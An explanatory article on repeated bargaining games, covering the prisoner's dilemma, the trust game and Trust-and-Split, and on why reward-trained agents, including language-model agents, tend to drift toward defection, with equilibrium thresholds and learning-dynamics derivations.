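# Cooperation and defection among reward-trained agents in repeated bargaining games

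## Trust games, splitting games and the agents that play them

Repeated bargaining games model two parties who meet many times and can each gain, at any one meeting, by letting the other down. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and economists, biologists and philosophers have worked on it ever since. Computer scientists now train software agents on the same games. An agent plays many rounds, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. When two agents train together, each seeking only its own reward, they often end up defecting in every round, although both would receive more reward if they cooperated.

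An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how cooperation can fail in a single exchange. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each of them would sooner have two caps than one, and a cap of the wrong colour than none. Each decides separately whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Bill does better by keeping his whatever Rose does, because he ends up with two caps instead of one if she hands hers over, and one instead of none if she doesn't. Rose can reason the same way, so both keep their caps, even though both would have preferred to swap.

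Suppose now that Bill and Rose meet every week with new caps. Bill can refuse to swap this week if Rose refused last week, and Rose, expecting this, has a reason to hand over her cap. Is a regular swap an equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain by changing behaviour alone? If so, will two agents who learn from experience reach it? And how will an agent that has learned to swap fare against a partner out to exploit it? An arrangement can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Two traders who each stop dealing after a betrayal may be in equilibrium, even though two learners who start from scratch never find that arrangement. A trader who always hands over the cap does well with a partner who does the same but keeps losing caps to one who doesn't.

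### The prisoner's dilemma

Bill and Rose's exchange has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The single round that players repeat is called the stage game. Here, both players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) also uses them. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

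| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names: the temptation T = 5 for defecting alone, the reward R = 3 for mutual cooperation, the punishment P = 1 for mutual defection, and the sucker's payoff S = 0 for cooperating alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting yields 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so it is the better choice whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round.

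For repeated play, theorists usually add the condition R ≥ (T + S)/2. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. Here, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for cooperation.

### The trust game

In many exchanges, one side pays first and then waits for the other to reciprocate. The trust game models this situation. *Decoding trust* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which a trustor starts with one unit of money and may send an amount x to a trustee, who receives it multiplied by a factor g. The trustee then either returns a fraction ω of the money received or keeps all of it. With g = 3, x = 1 and ω = 0.5, the trustor sends the whole unit, the trustee receives 3 units, and an honest trustee returns 1.5.

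| What the players do | Trustor's payoff | Trustee's payoff | With g = 3, x = 1, ω = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor sends, trustee returns a share | 1 + (gω − 1)x | (1 − ω)gx | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Trustor sends, trustee keeps everything | 1 − x | gx | 0 and 3 |
| Trustor sends nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

Nothing forces the trustee to return any money. In a single anonymous round, the trustee gets 3 by keeping the money and 1.5 by sharing it, so a trustee who cares only about money keeps it. A trustor who foresees this sends nothing, and the pair end with 1 and 0 when they could have had 1.5 each. People in laboratories behave differently. Zheng and colleagues report from earlier experiments that trustors send half of their money on average and trustees return 37% of the proceeds.

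Only the trustee can defect in this game, by keeping the money. A trustor who sends nothing may be overcautious but takes nothing from anyone. Defection doesn't change the players' combined payoff in the round where it happens, which is still 3, but the combined payoff falls later, when the trustor stops sending money.

The trust game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the players swap roles from round to round, as they do in Zheng and colleagues' simulations. Two players who always send and always share average 1.5 each per round. Two who never do either average 0.5, because each gets 1 as trustor and 0 as trustee. When one of each kind play together, the player who sends and shares gets nothing in either role, while the other gets 3 as trustee and keeps 1 as trustor, an average of 2. The averages 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 follow the prisoner's dilemma order, T > R > P > S.

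### Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues designed a third game, Trust-and-Split, for language models because it requires conversation. Two players divide 10 coins. Each privately draws a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand, called the upper hand, and 1 point to the player with the lower hand. The players take turns sending one message each, in which they may write whatever they like, and then simultaneously claim a number of coins. Both see the hands and the claims before the next round begins.

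The claims need not add up to 10, so the game needs a rule for dividing the coins. Piche and colleagues took theirs from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. If the players claim p₁ and p₂ out of q coins, the first player receives

q · p₁ / max(q, p₁ + p₂)

and the second receives the same expression with p₂ on top. Claims of 6 and 4 fit within the 10 coins, so both players get what they asked for. Claims of 10 and 10 add up to 20, and each player gets 5. Claims of 3 and 3 leave four coins with nobody. That last case is the work of the max: under plain proportional division, claims of 3 and 3 would give the same result as claims of 10 and 10.

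The best joint plan is to report hands truthfully and let the player with the upper hand take all the coins. That player earns 100 points and the other earns 0. On average, each player holds the upper hand half the time and earns 50 points a round. A greedy player claims all 10 coins whatever their hand. The table shows the payoffs for the three possible pairings of a player, A, and a partner, B.

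| Pairing | A's points with the upper hand | A's points with the lower hand | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Both greedy | 50 | 5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| A greedy, B an unconditional cooperator | 100 | 5 | 52.5 | 25 |

In the last row, greed changes the outcome only when A holds the lower hand. Both players then claim 10 coins and get 5 each. A gains 5 points, and B gets 50 instead of 100.

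With T = 52.5, R = 50, P = 27.5 and S = 25, the averages again have the order of a prisoner's dilemma, and steady cooperation beats turn-taking, which would average 38.75. The temptation to defect is much weaker than in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Whatever the partner does, greed earns a player 2.5 more points a round and lowers the partner's score by 25. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, base their whole analysis on games of this form, in which a cooperator gives up c to bring the partner a larger benefit b. Here c/b is one tenth. If agents defect even in this game, the size of the gain from defecting is a poor explanation for their behavior.

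A player can defect in Trust-and-Split by claiming coins that the partner values more or by lying about their own hand. Piche and colleagues instruct a language model to play tit-for-tat by retaliating if its partner did either. Claiming all 10 coins is defection only if the claimant holds the lower hand, since a cooperator with the upper hand makes the same claim. The partner can verify who held which hand only after the round.

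A lie does damage by changing what the partner claims. Suppose B holds rock and truthfully announces it, while A holds scissors but announces paper. B now believes that A has the upper hand and claims nothing. A takes all 10 coins, which are worth 10 points to A, and B gets 0 instead of the 50 points B would have received if both had claimed all the coins. If every such lie worked, the greedy player would average 55 points and the cooperator 0. Successful lying therefore roughly doubles the harm greed does to the cooperator and gains the greedy player another 2.5 points on average.

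Trained language models come close to these figures. Piche and colleagues measured averages of 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents and 49.9 for pairs of cooperative ones. When the two types played each other, the cooperative agents averaged 17.5 and the greedy agents 50.6. Both of these averages are below the calculated values, probably because the cooperative agents sometimes misjudged who had the upper hand.

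### Trust and enforced contracts

Trust-and-Split descends from a negotiation game in which two agents took turns proposing how to divide several kinds of items, and each round paid out according to the proposal they agreed on. An agent could hold out for better terms, but could not accept a division and then take more. Duque and colleagues replaced the agreed proposal with simultaneous claims, so that every round yields a payoff for a learning agent to learn from. The change also made agreements non-binding, so each player in Trust-and-Split can still claim all 10 coins, whatever the two have told each other.

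Suppose a court could compel the trustee to return the share ω. With g = 3, x = 1 and ω = 1/2, the trustor would get back 1.5 instead of keeping 1, and so would send the money even to a stranger in a single round. The players would still have to bargain over the share. Any ω between one third and 1 leaves both better off than no deal, but the trustor wants a higher ω and the trustee a lower one. Without an enforceable contract, they may agree completely on the share and still fail to make the exchange, because each doubts that the other will deliver.

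In Trust-and-Split, a contract would also have to cover the messages. If it bound the players to give all the coins to whoever has the upper hand, the player with the lower hand would have a strong incentive to lie about who has it, unless lying were penalized once the hands were revealed.

### How the agents learn

A *policy* is an agent's complete rule of behaviour, which gives the probability of each action in every situation the agent can observe. Its form varies between studies. Zheng and colleagues' agents keep a table of numbers for each role and usually take the action with the highest entry. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents consist of two probabilities. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), the policy is a small language model that receives the rules and the last pair of moves and outputs a single token, such as C or D.

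The *return* is the total reward an agent collects over a game, with later rewards counting for less. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … in successive rounds, the return is r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …. The discount factor δ (γ in many papers) is between 0 and 1 and is the weight of a reward one round later. Three rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 points each, with δ = 0.9, give a return of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13. The stage game determines how large δ must be for cooperation to be worth keeping.

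The *advantage* of an action is the return an agent can expect after taking it, minus the average return it can expect from the same situation under its current policy. If the advantage is positive, the action did better than the agent's usual behaviour, and training makes it more probable. To estimate the advantage, Piche and colleagues let their agents play several complete games with the same random draws, so that the hands are identical and only the agents' choices differ. They then subtract the mean return in the other games from the return in each game. If one game brought 60 points and the others averaged 50, the moves in that game have an advantage of 10.

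*Own-payoff training* adjusts a policy to raise the agent's own expected return, without considering the partner's. It can still account for the future, because the return includes later rounds. If defecting today makes the partner defect tomorrow, the agent's return includes the resulting loss. An alternative is to reward each agent with the sum of both payoffs, which is how Piche and colleagues produced their cooperative agents.

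A *naive learner* treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment whenever it updates its policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues use two such learners as their baseline, which play a game and then update at the same time. A naive learner can still learn that its partner retaliates, because retaliation is part of the partner's current policy and affects the rewards. But it does not account for the fact that the partner is also learning, or that its own behaviour in one game affects the partner's policy in the next.

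In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself, usually the latest version. This removes the need for a separate partner, but the agent can end up playing well against its recent self and badly against other opponents, including its own earlier versions. Piche and colleagues therefore store old versions and, when training for robustness, draw some of the opponents from them.

### Reference strategies

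Researchers describe what agents have learned by comparing it with a few simple strategies, defined here as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each row gives the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The player's own move comes first, so CD means "I cooperated and my partner defected". Every strategy except always-defect cooperates in the first round.

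| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | f | 1 | f |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. The generous form forgives a defection with probability f, the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, f is one third. With the average payoffs of Trust-and-Split, f is 0.9, because a partner there gains so little from greed that even rare punishment outweighs the gain. Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. Pavlov repeats its last move after a good payoff (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0).

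The strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the pair take turns defecting until another accident occurs. Two grim-trigger players end up defecting permanently. Two Pavlov players both defect once, then return to cooperation. But Pavlov does worse than tit-for-tat against always-defect. It cooperates every other round and averages 0.5 a round, while tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that.

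Wolfe and Plotkin describe a strategy that depends only on the partner's last move with two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference r = p − q is the *degree of reciprocity*. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and generous tit-for-tat has r = 1 − f, where f is its probability of cooperating after a defection. Always-defect and always-cooperate both have r = 0 because neither responds to what the partner did.

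## When repetition makes cooperation worth keeping

Bill and Rose will keep swapping caps only if next week's swap matters enough to them this week. The discount factor δ measures how much it matters, and the payoffs determine how large δ must be. If δ is large enough, cooperation is an equilibrium, and two players who already cooperate have no reason to stop. But two agents who start from scratch may never begin to cooperate, because always-defect is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating earns 0 instead of 1 and doesn't change what happens afterwards.

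### Weighing one defection against its consequences

Suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who defects gains some amount G in that round and then loses some amount L in every later round, compared with continued cooperation. Seen from the round of the defection, the later losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L + … = Lδ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth keeping if this sum is at least G, which means

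δ ≥ G / (G + L).

In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is T − R and the loss in each later round is R − P. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round, so the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.6, permanent cooperation earns 7.5 and defection earns 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperation earns 5 and defection about 5.7, so the player defects.

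No other threat could sustain cooperation in every round at a lower δ, because a player can always secure P by defecting and grim trigger already limits a defector to P in every later round. Less steady cooperation can require less patience. Two players can sustain a pattern of taking turns exploiting each other when δ is at least 0.25, because the one who cooperates alone gives up 1 point now and collects 5 in the next round.

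The sucker's payoff S doesn't appear in the condition. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales the payoffs so that T is 1 and P is 0. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium if r + δ ≥ 1, where r is the rescaled reward for mutual cooperation. S doesn't matter here because a player can't receive it by betraying a cooperator. But a learner does receive it when it tries cooperating with a partner who still defects, so a very low S could discourage agents from reaching an equilibrium that would be stable once reached.

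### Thresholds for the other games

The same reasoning applies to the trust game and Trust-and-Split. The thresholds below are calculated from the rules of those games, not measured in experiments, and assume that both players use a form of grim trigger.

Take first a trust game in which the same player is always the trustee. By keeping everything, the trustee gains ωgx, the share it should have returned. If the trustor never sends money again, the trustee loses its own share, (1 − ω)gx, in every later round. The gain and the loss add up to gx, so the condition is simply

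δ ≥ ω.

The multiplier g and the amount x do not affect the trustee's decision. A trustor can rely on a trustee with δ = 0.4 to return 40% of the money but not 50%. The trustor profits only if gω > 1. With g = 3, the share ω must be above one third, so no constant share can work for both players unless the trustee's δ is also above one third.

When the players swap roles every round, honesty requires more patience. With g = 3, x = 1 and ω = 0.5, an honest pair earn 1.5 each in every round. A trustee who keeps the money gets 3 now. In the next round it is the trustor, sends nothing and keeps its 1 unit. In the round after that it is the trustee again and receives nothing. Honesty is worth keeping if

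1.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ²),

which simplifies to 6δ² + δ − 3 ≥ 0 and gives a threshold of about 0.63. With fixed roles and the same share, the threshold is 0.5. Alternation raises it because the cheat loses only half a unit in each round as trustor, and the first of these mild rounds comes straight after the betrayal.

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy claim with the lower hand gains 5 points, but Piche and colleagues' rules expose it before the next round. If both players are greedy from then on, the cheating player averages 27.5 points a round instead of 50, a loss of 22.5. Cooperation is therefore worth keeping if δ is at least 5/(5 + 22.5), or about 0.18. A successful lie about the hand gains 10 points, but a δ of about 0.31 is still enough.

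A player can choose when to defect and will wait for the round in which it gains most by doing so. Average payoffs spread that gain over all rounds, so putting them into the formula for the prisoner's dilemma gives thresholds that are too low: one third for the trust game with alternating roles and 0.1 for Trust-and-Split.

### Known and unknown endings

These calculations all assume that another round is always possible. Suppose instead that Bill and Rose know they will meet exactly ten times. In the tenth week, neither can punish a refusal later, so both keep their caps. Both can foresee this in the ninth week, and since nothing they do then will affect the tenth, they keep their caps that week too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier week. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*,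 give the prisoner's dilemma as the classic case, in which the only equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds is defection in every round.

Hiding the exact number of rounds isn't enough to stop the backward induction argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a shopkeeper, Jones, and a customer, Smith. Jones can make at most one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so the two will certainly do business fewer than 10¹² times. If they ever reached that last possible sale, they would have no reason to be honest in it, and the induction could start from there. The objection is that Smith and Jones don't know the probability of a further sale at every stage, and neither can assume that the other has worked it out.

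A constant chance of another round removes the problem. If the game continues with probability p after each round, no round is certain to be the last, and the players face the same prospects every time they meet. A payoff one round later is worth p times as much as a payoff now, because the player may never receive it, so p acts as a discount factor. If the agent also discounts payoffs because they come later, the two factors multiply. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 and a continuation probability of 0.8 give an effective δ of 0.72.

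Cooperation can be worth keeping in these games even when they are expected to last only a few rounds. If δ is the probability that the game continues after each round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

| Game | Gain from defecting | Loss in each later round | Smallest δ | Average length at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| Trust game, fixed roles, ω = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
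| Trust game, alternating roles | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 in turn | 0.63 | 2.7 rounds |
| Trust-and-Split, greedy claim | 5 | 22.5 | 0.18 | 1.2 rounds |
| Trust-and-Split, successful lie | 10 | 22.5 | 0.31 | 1.4 rounds |

If agents with a high discount factor defect in games much longer than this, it can't be because the future was too short to make cooperation worthwhile.

People don't behave as backward induction predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they play long games of fixed length much like games without a known end, except in the final few rounds. Limited memory may be one reason players cooperate even when they know the end. A player who plans to cooperate until the last round has to count rounds, which an agent that responds only to the last pair of moves cannot do. The encyclopedia cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that frequent cooperation can be an equilibrium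 among players with limited computing ability. Doubt about the partner can also lead players to cooperate. If Rose thinks Bill might be a tit-for-tat player, she has a reason to cooperate until near the end. Even a perfectly calculating Bill then has a reason to do the same, because he wants her to keep thinking he might play tit-for-tat.

### The folk theorem

Grim trigger is only one of many ways to hold a repeated game together. Fudenberg and Maskin proved how many outcomes patient players can sustain. Their result is a version of the folk theorem, and it requires two definitions. A pair of average payoffs is *feasible* if the players can produce it by some mixture of the stage game's outcomes. A player's *minimax payoff*, m, is the lowest level to which the partner can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, m is P, since a player can always defect.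 The theorem concerns the set

V* = {(v₁, v₂) feasible, with v₁ > m₁ and v₂ > m₂}.

For every pair (v₁, v₂) in V*, there is some δ* < 1 such that, for all δ between δ* and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with average payoffs v₁ and v₂. The average is (1 − δ) times the discounted return, so a player who earns 3 points in every round averages 3. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the players' strategies remain best replies to each other after every possible history, which rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out.

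Sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible division of the gains that gives each more than the lowest payoff the other can force on them. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, each player holds the other to this minimax payoff for a set number of rounds after a deviation, and then both return to the agreed path. If either player breaks off the punishment early, it starts again. A simpler threat is enough in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round, so the players can threaten to defect for ever after a deviation, as James Friedman had shown in the 1970s.

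The theorem is usually favorable to cooperation, since (3, 3) belongs to V* in the standard game, but so do many worse outcomes. Suppose Rose cooperates in every round while Bill alternates between cooperating and defecting. Bill averages about 4 and Rose about 1.5. Both get more than 1, and if any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection, neither has a reason to depart from it once δ reaches about 0.84. Rose accepts Bill's defection every other round because permanent defection would leave her worse off. Two agents may both be willing to cooperate and still disagree over which of these equilibria to play.

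Uncertainty about the partner doesn't narrow the range of possible outcomes either. Fudenberg and Maskin also studied long games with a known end in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning it follows a fixed pattern of rewards and punishments. By varying the pattern, they could obtain approximately any outcome in V*, however small the chance.

Always-defect is also an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no way to choose among these equilibria. Wolfe and Plotkin start from this problem and argue that only a theory of how agents change their strategies can predict which ones they will end up with.

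### Equilibrium and learning can disagree

Restricting agents to simple strategies leaves considerably fewer equilibria. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, examined the 16 strategies that choose a definite action after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They asked which of these are a best reply to themselves after all four outcomes, including any that the strategy would never produce. The table applies their conditions to the standard payoffs and to those in their simulations.

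| Both players use | Condition | T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | T, R, P, S = 6, 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | None | Any δ | Any δ |
| Grim trigger | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > 0.5 | δ > 0.4 |
| Pavlov | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Never | δ > 0.67 |
| Tit-for-tat | Holds only for exceptional payoffs | Never | Never |

Pavlov fails with the standard payoffs because its punishment is too brief. A defector gains 2 points, loses 2 in the next round and then returns to full cooperation. Since the loss comes later, any discounting makes the defection profitable.

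Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. With the standard payoffs, two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating are in equilibrium if δ is at least two thirds. But if one defects by accident and the other retaliates, they take turns defecting and each earns an average of 2.5 a round. A patient player would do better to ignore the accident and keep earning 3, and so has no incentive to carry out the threat that deters defection.

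Usui and Ueda then tested how a Q-learning agent learns against a fixed partner. Such an agent keeps a table of estimated returns for each action in each situation and revises an entry whenever it tries that action. With the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0, the best reply to grim trigger is to cooperate if δ is above 0.4 and to defect if it is below. The agent adopted grim trigger at δ = 0.9, but it also did so at δ = 0.2, where it should have learned to defect.

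This happened because the learner could rarely try the profitable alternative. Once it had defected against a cooperating partner, that partner never cooperated again, so the learner could revise its estimate of that move's value only once. The estimate stayed too low, while the one for mutual cooperation kept rising. When Usui and Ueda made the partner choose the wrong action 1% of the time, play could occasionally return to mutual cooperation. The learner then had more chances to find out what defecting was worth, and at δ = 0.2 it settled on always-defect. Without these errors, it had learned to cooperate even though cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. Too little experience could equally well keep an agent from discovering that cooperation pays.

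### When honest partners look like defectors

Grim trigger fares much worse when both players use it and either can make a mistake. Suppose each defects by accident in 1% of rounds. The chance that neither does so in a given round is 0.99², or about 98%, so cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. Only about 13% of pairs would still be cooperating after 100 rounds.

Tit-for-tat doesn't solve the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if two tit-for-tat players make any errors at all, each will average (R + P + S + T)/4 in the long run. With the standard payoffs, that is 2.25, the same as they would get by tossing coins.

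A trust game with unreliable payments shows why the discount threshold doesn't reveal this. The trustee returns half of 3 units, as before, but one payment in ten is lost on the way. Both players can see that no money arrived, but the trustor can't tell a lost payment from a theft. If roles are fixed and the trustor never forgives, the trustee should stay honest when 0.9δ ≥ 0.5, so the threshold for δ rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56. Yet trade breaks down after ten rounds on average, even though nobody has cheated. With δ = 0.9, the honest trustee's expected discounted payoff falls from 15 to 7.9.

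The trustor could instead stop sending money for two rounds after a missing payment and then resume. An honest trustee would then expect 12.8 over the whole game, compared with 12.3 if it keeps the money once and then goes back to being honest. It therefore has no reason to steal, and in the long run the pair trade in about 83% of rounds. The best punishment under noise is the shortest one that still deters stealing. A one-round pause is too short, because stealing would bring 14.1 and honesty 13.8.

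*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) reports a similar advantage for limited retaliation in a different setting, where players revise their planned actions until a deadline. When players occasionally make mistakes, strategies that retaliate for a limited time earn high payoffs, while grim trigger punishes a mistake until the deadline.

The folk theorem also holds under noise, provided that what the players observe is informative enough. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, consider players who see only a public outcome that depends partly on chance. Their central condition is that a deviation by one player must not produce the same probabilities of outcomes as a deviation by another. Two business partners who see only their joint profit may not meet this condition, because if profits fall in the same way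 whoever has been idle, neither can tell whom to punish. The unreliable trust game doesn't have this problem, since only the trustee can withhold a payment. The theorem also requires both players to see the same thing, as they do in that game. It doesn't cover a case in which the trustee believes the money arrived and the trustor knows that it didn't.

*Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) finds that defectors can exploit a forgiving strategy if cooperation isn't valuable enough, and that forgiveness also fails in a population full of exploiters. More noise doesn't always justify more forgiveness. As a tit-for-tat player's error rate approaches one half, its moves become indistinguishable from random ones, and the best reply is to defect every time.

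## Why gradient learners drift toward defection

Two agents that start from scratch have to find cooperation before any threat can protect it, and researchers saw early on that this is hard. In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) trained Q-learning agents to play against either tit-for-tat or another learner. The agents all learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat but had more trouble against other learners. A learning partner keeps changing, so an agent's estimates go out of date. Unlike tit-for-tat, the learning partner also had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Agents that considered more past rounds and experimented for longer did best.

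Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found the same difficulty with gradient learners. A gradient learner repeatedly makes a small change to its policy in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, which is called the gradient. Foerster and colleagues used pairs of naive gradient learners as the baseline for LOLA, a rule that makes an agent take its partner's learning into account.

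### The argument for defection

The usual explanation of why naive pairs defect has four steps:

1. Each learner treats its partner's current policy as fixed.
2. An untrained partner reciprocates weakly.
3. Against such a partner, extra cooperation costs more than it brings back.
4. Both learners therefore cooperate less, their reciprocity weakens further, and neither gets a reason to turn back.

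Suppose Rose hands over her cap in half of all weeks, whatever Bill did the week before. Each time Bill cooperates, he gives up a cap without making Rose any more likely to give him hers, so he cooperates less often. If Bill also ignores what Rose did the week before, she cooperates less often too.

The learners that Wolfe and Plotkin study optimize their average payoff over an endless game, so a loss in the distant future counts as much as a loss now. They are short-sighted about learning but not about payoffs, so impatience does not explain their drift toward defection.

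### How much reciprocity is enough

Wolfe and Plotkin worked out exactly how weak a partner's reciprocity must be for this argument to hold. With c as the cost of cooperating and b as the benefit to the partner, let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of rounds in which the learner and its partner cooperate in the long run. The partner cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection and q₂ + r₂ after cooperation, where r₂ is its degree of reciprocity. So

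x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁.

The learner's average payoff is bx₂ − cx₁, which becomes

bq₂ + (br₂ − c)x₁.

The learner controls only x₁. Each extra unit of cooperation subtracts c from its payoff and adds br₂, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r₂ is greater than c/b.

The learner can change x₁ through its own p₁ and q₁, the second of which is its forgiveness. Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient can be written as

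- for p₁: (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)
- for q₁: (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂).

The learner uses p₁ only after the partner cooperates, which happens in a fraction x₂ of rounds, and q₁ in the rest. The denominator accounts for the chain of responses when both players reciprocate, in which one extra act of cooperation prompts another, and so on.

Take b = 1 and c = 0.5, so that the threshold is 0.5, and a learner with p₁ = q₁ = 0.5.

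| Partner's p and q | Degree of reciprocity | br₂ − c | How often the partner cooperates | Gradient for p₁ | Gradient for q₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 50% | +0.15 | +0.15 |

This learner learns to defect against one partner and cooperate with the other, even though both cooperate with it half the time. Treating the partner as fixed therefore isn't enough to produce defection. A naive learner will cooperate more if its partner already reciprocates strongly, which fits what Sandholm and Crites found with tit-for-tat.

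But a naive learner has no reason to become a good reciprocator itself. Against any single partner, the gradients for p₁ and q₁ have the same sign, so the learner never has an incentive to both return cooperation more reliably and punish defection more reliably. Doing both would teach the partner to cooperate, but the learner's calculation leaves out what the partner might learn.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, give an example of how much reciprocity matters. Two learners that begin as unconditional cooperators end up defecting, while two that begin with tit-for-tat keep cooperating. Both pairs cooperate fully at first, but the unconditional cooperators have a degree of reciprocity of 0.

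The threshold changes with the payoffs. For Trust-and-Split's average payoffs, it is only 0.1. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a formula that covers any prisoner's dilemma. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, more cooperation pays if

r₂ > (1 + x₂) / (4 − x₁).

For cooperation to start or continue, the partner's degree of reciprocity must be above 0.25 when both players almost always defect, 0.43 when both cooperate half the time, and 0.67 when both almost always cooperate. Starting cooperation among defectors therefore takes less reciprocity than maintaining it among cooperators. Generous tit-for-tat has a degree of reciprocity of 0.67 in this game, equal to the highest of these thresholds.

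Untrained partners seldom reciprocate this strongly. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, one partner in eight has a degree of reciprocity above 0.5. Only about 40% exceed Trust-and-Split's threshold of 0.1, so most random partners would discourage cooperation even there. A partner that ignores the previous round has a degree of reciprocity of 0, so it discourages cooperation however little an agent gives up by cooperating.

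The claim that reciprocity weakens further is less certain. Take two identical learners with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, again with a threshold of 0.5. Their degree of reciprocity is 0.4, and they cooperate in a third of rounds. Because each faces defection twice as often as cooperation, its forgiveness, q, falls twice as fast as p. After one step with a learning rate of 0.2, p is 0.592 and q is 0.184. Cooperation has dropped from 33% to 31% of rounds, but the degree of reciprocity has risen slightly, to 0.408.

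Wolfe and Plotkin prove that identical learners can't escape defection by this route if their learning rate is at most 0.25. Their steps get smaller as their degree of reciprocity approaches the threshold c/b, which it never crosses, and neither p nor q ever rises. The argument for defection requires only the weaker claim that cooperation declines before reciprocity becomes strong enough to make cooperating advantageous.

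### Equal and unequal learning rates

Learners that aren't identical may fare better. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing all the others, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each learner started with random values of p and q between 0.001 and 0.999. The learning rate, which sets how far a learner moves along the gradient at each step, was 0.2 for every learner in one population and varied evenly from 0.01 to 0.39 in the other.

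Forgiveness (q) collapsed first in both populations. Against a random mixture of partners, every learner does better by reducing both p and q, even if it starts near tit-for-tat. But as defection spreads, learners encounter less cooperation, so p hardly affects their payoffs and learning mainly reduces q. In a population of only defectors, q would fall 999 times as fast as p.

The slow learners benefited from this change, but the fast ones had already lost much of both p and q by the time it happened. Slow learners that started with a high p had hardly moved by then, so they stopped forgiving defection while still reliably returning cooperation.

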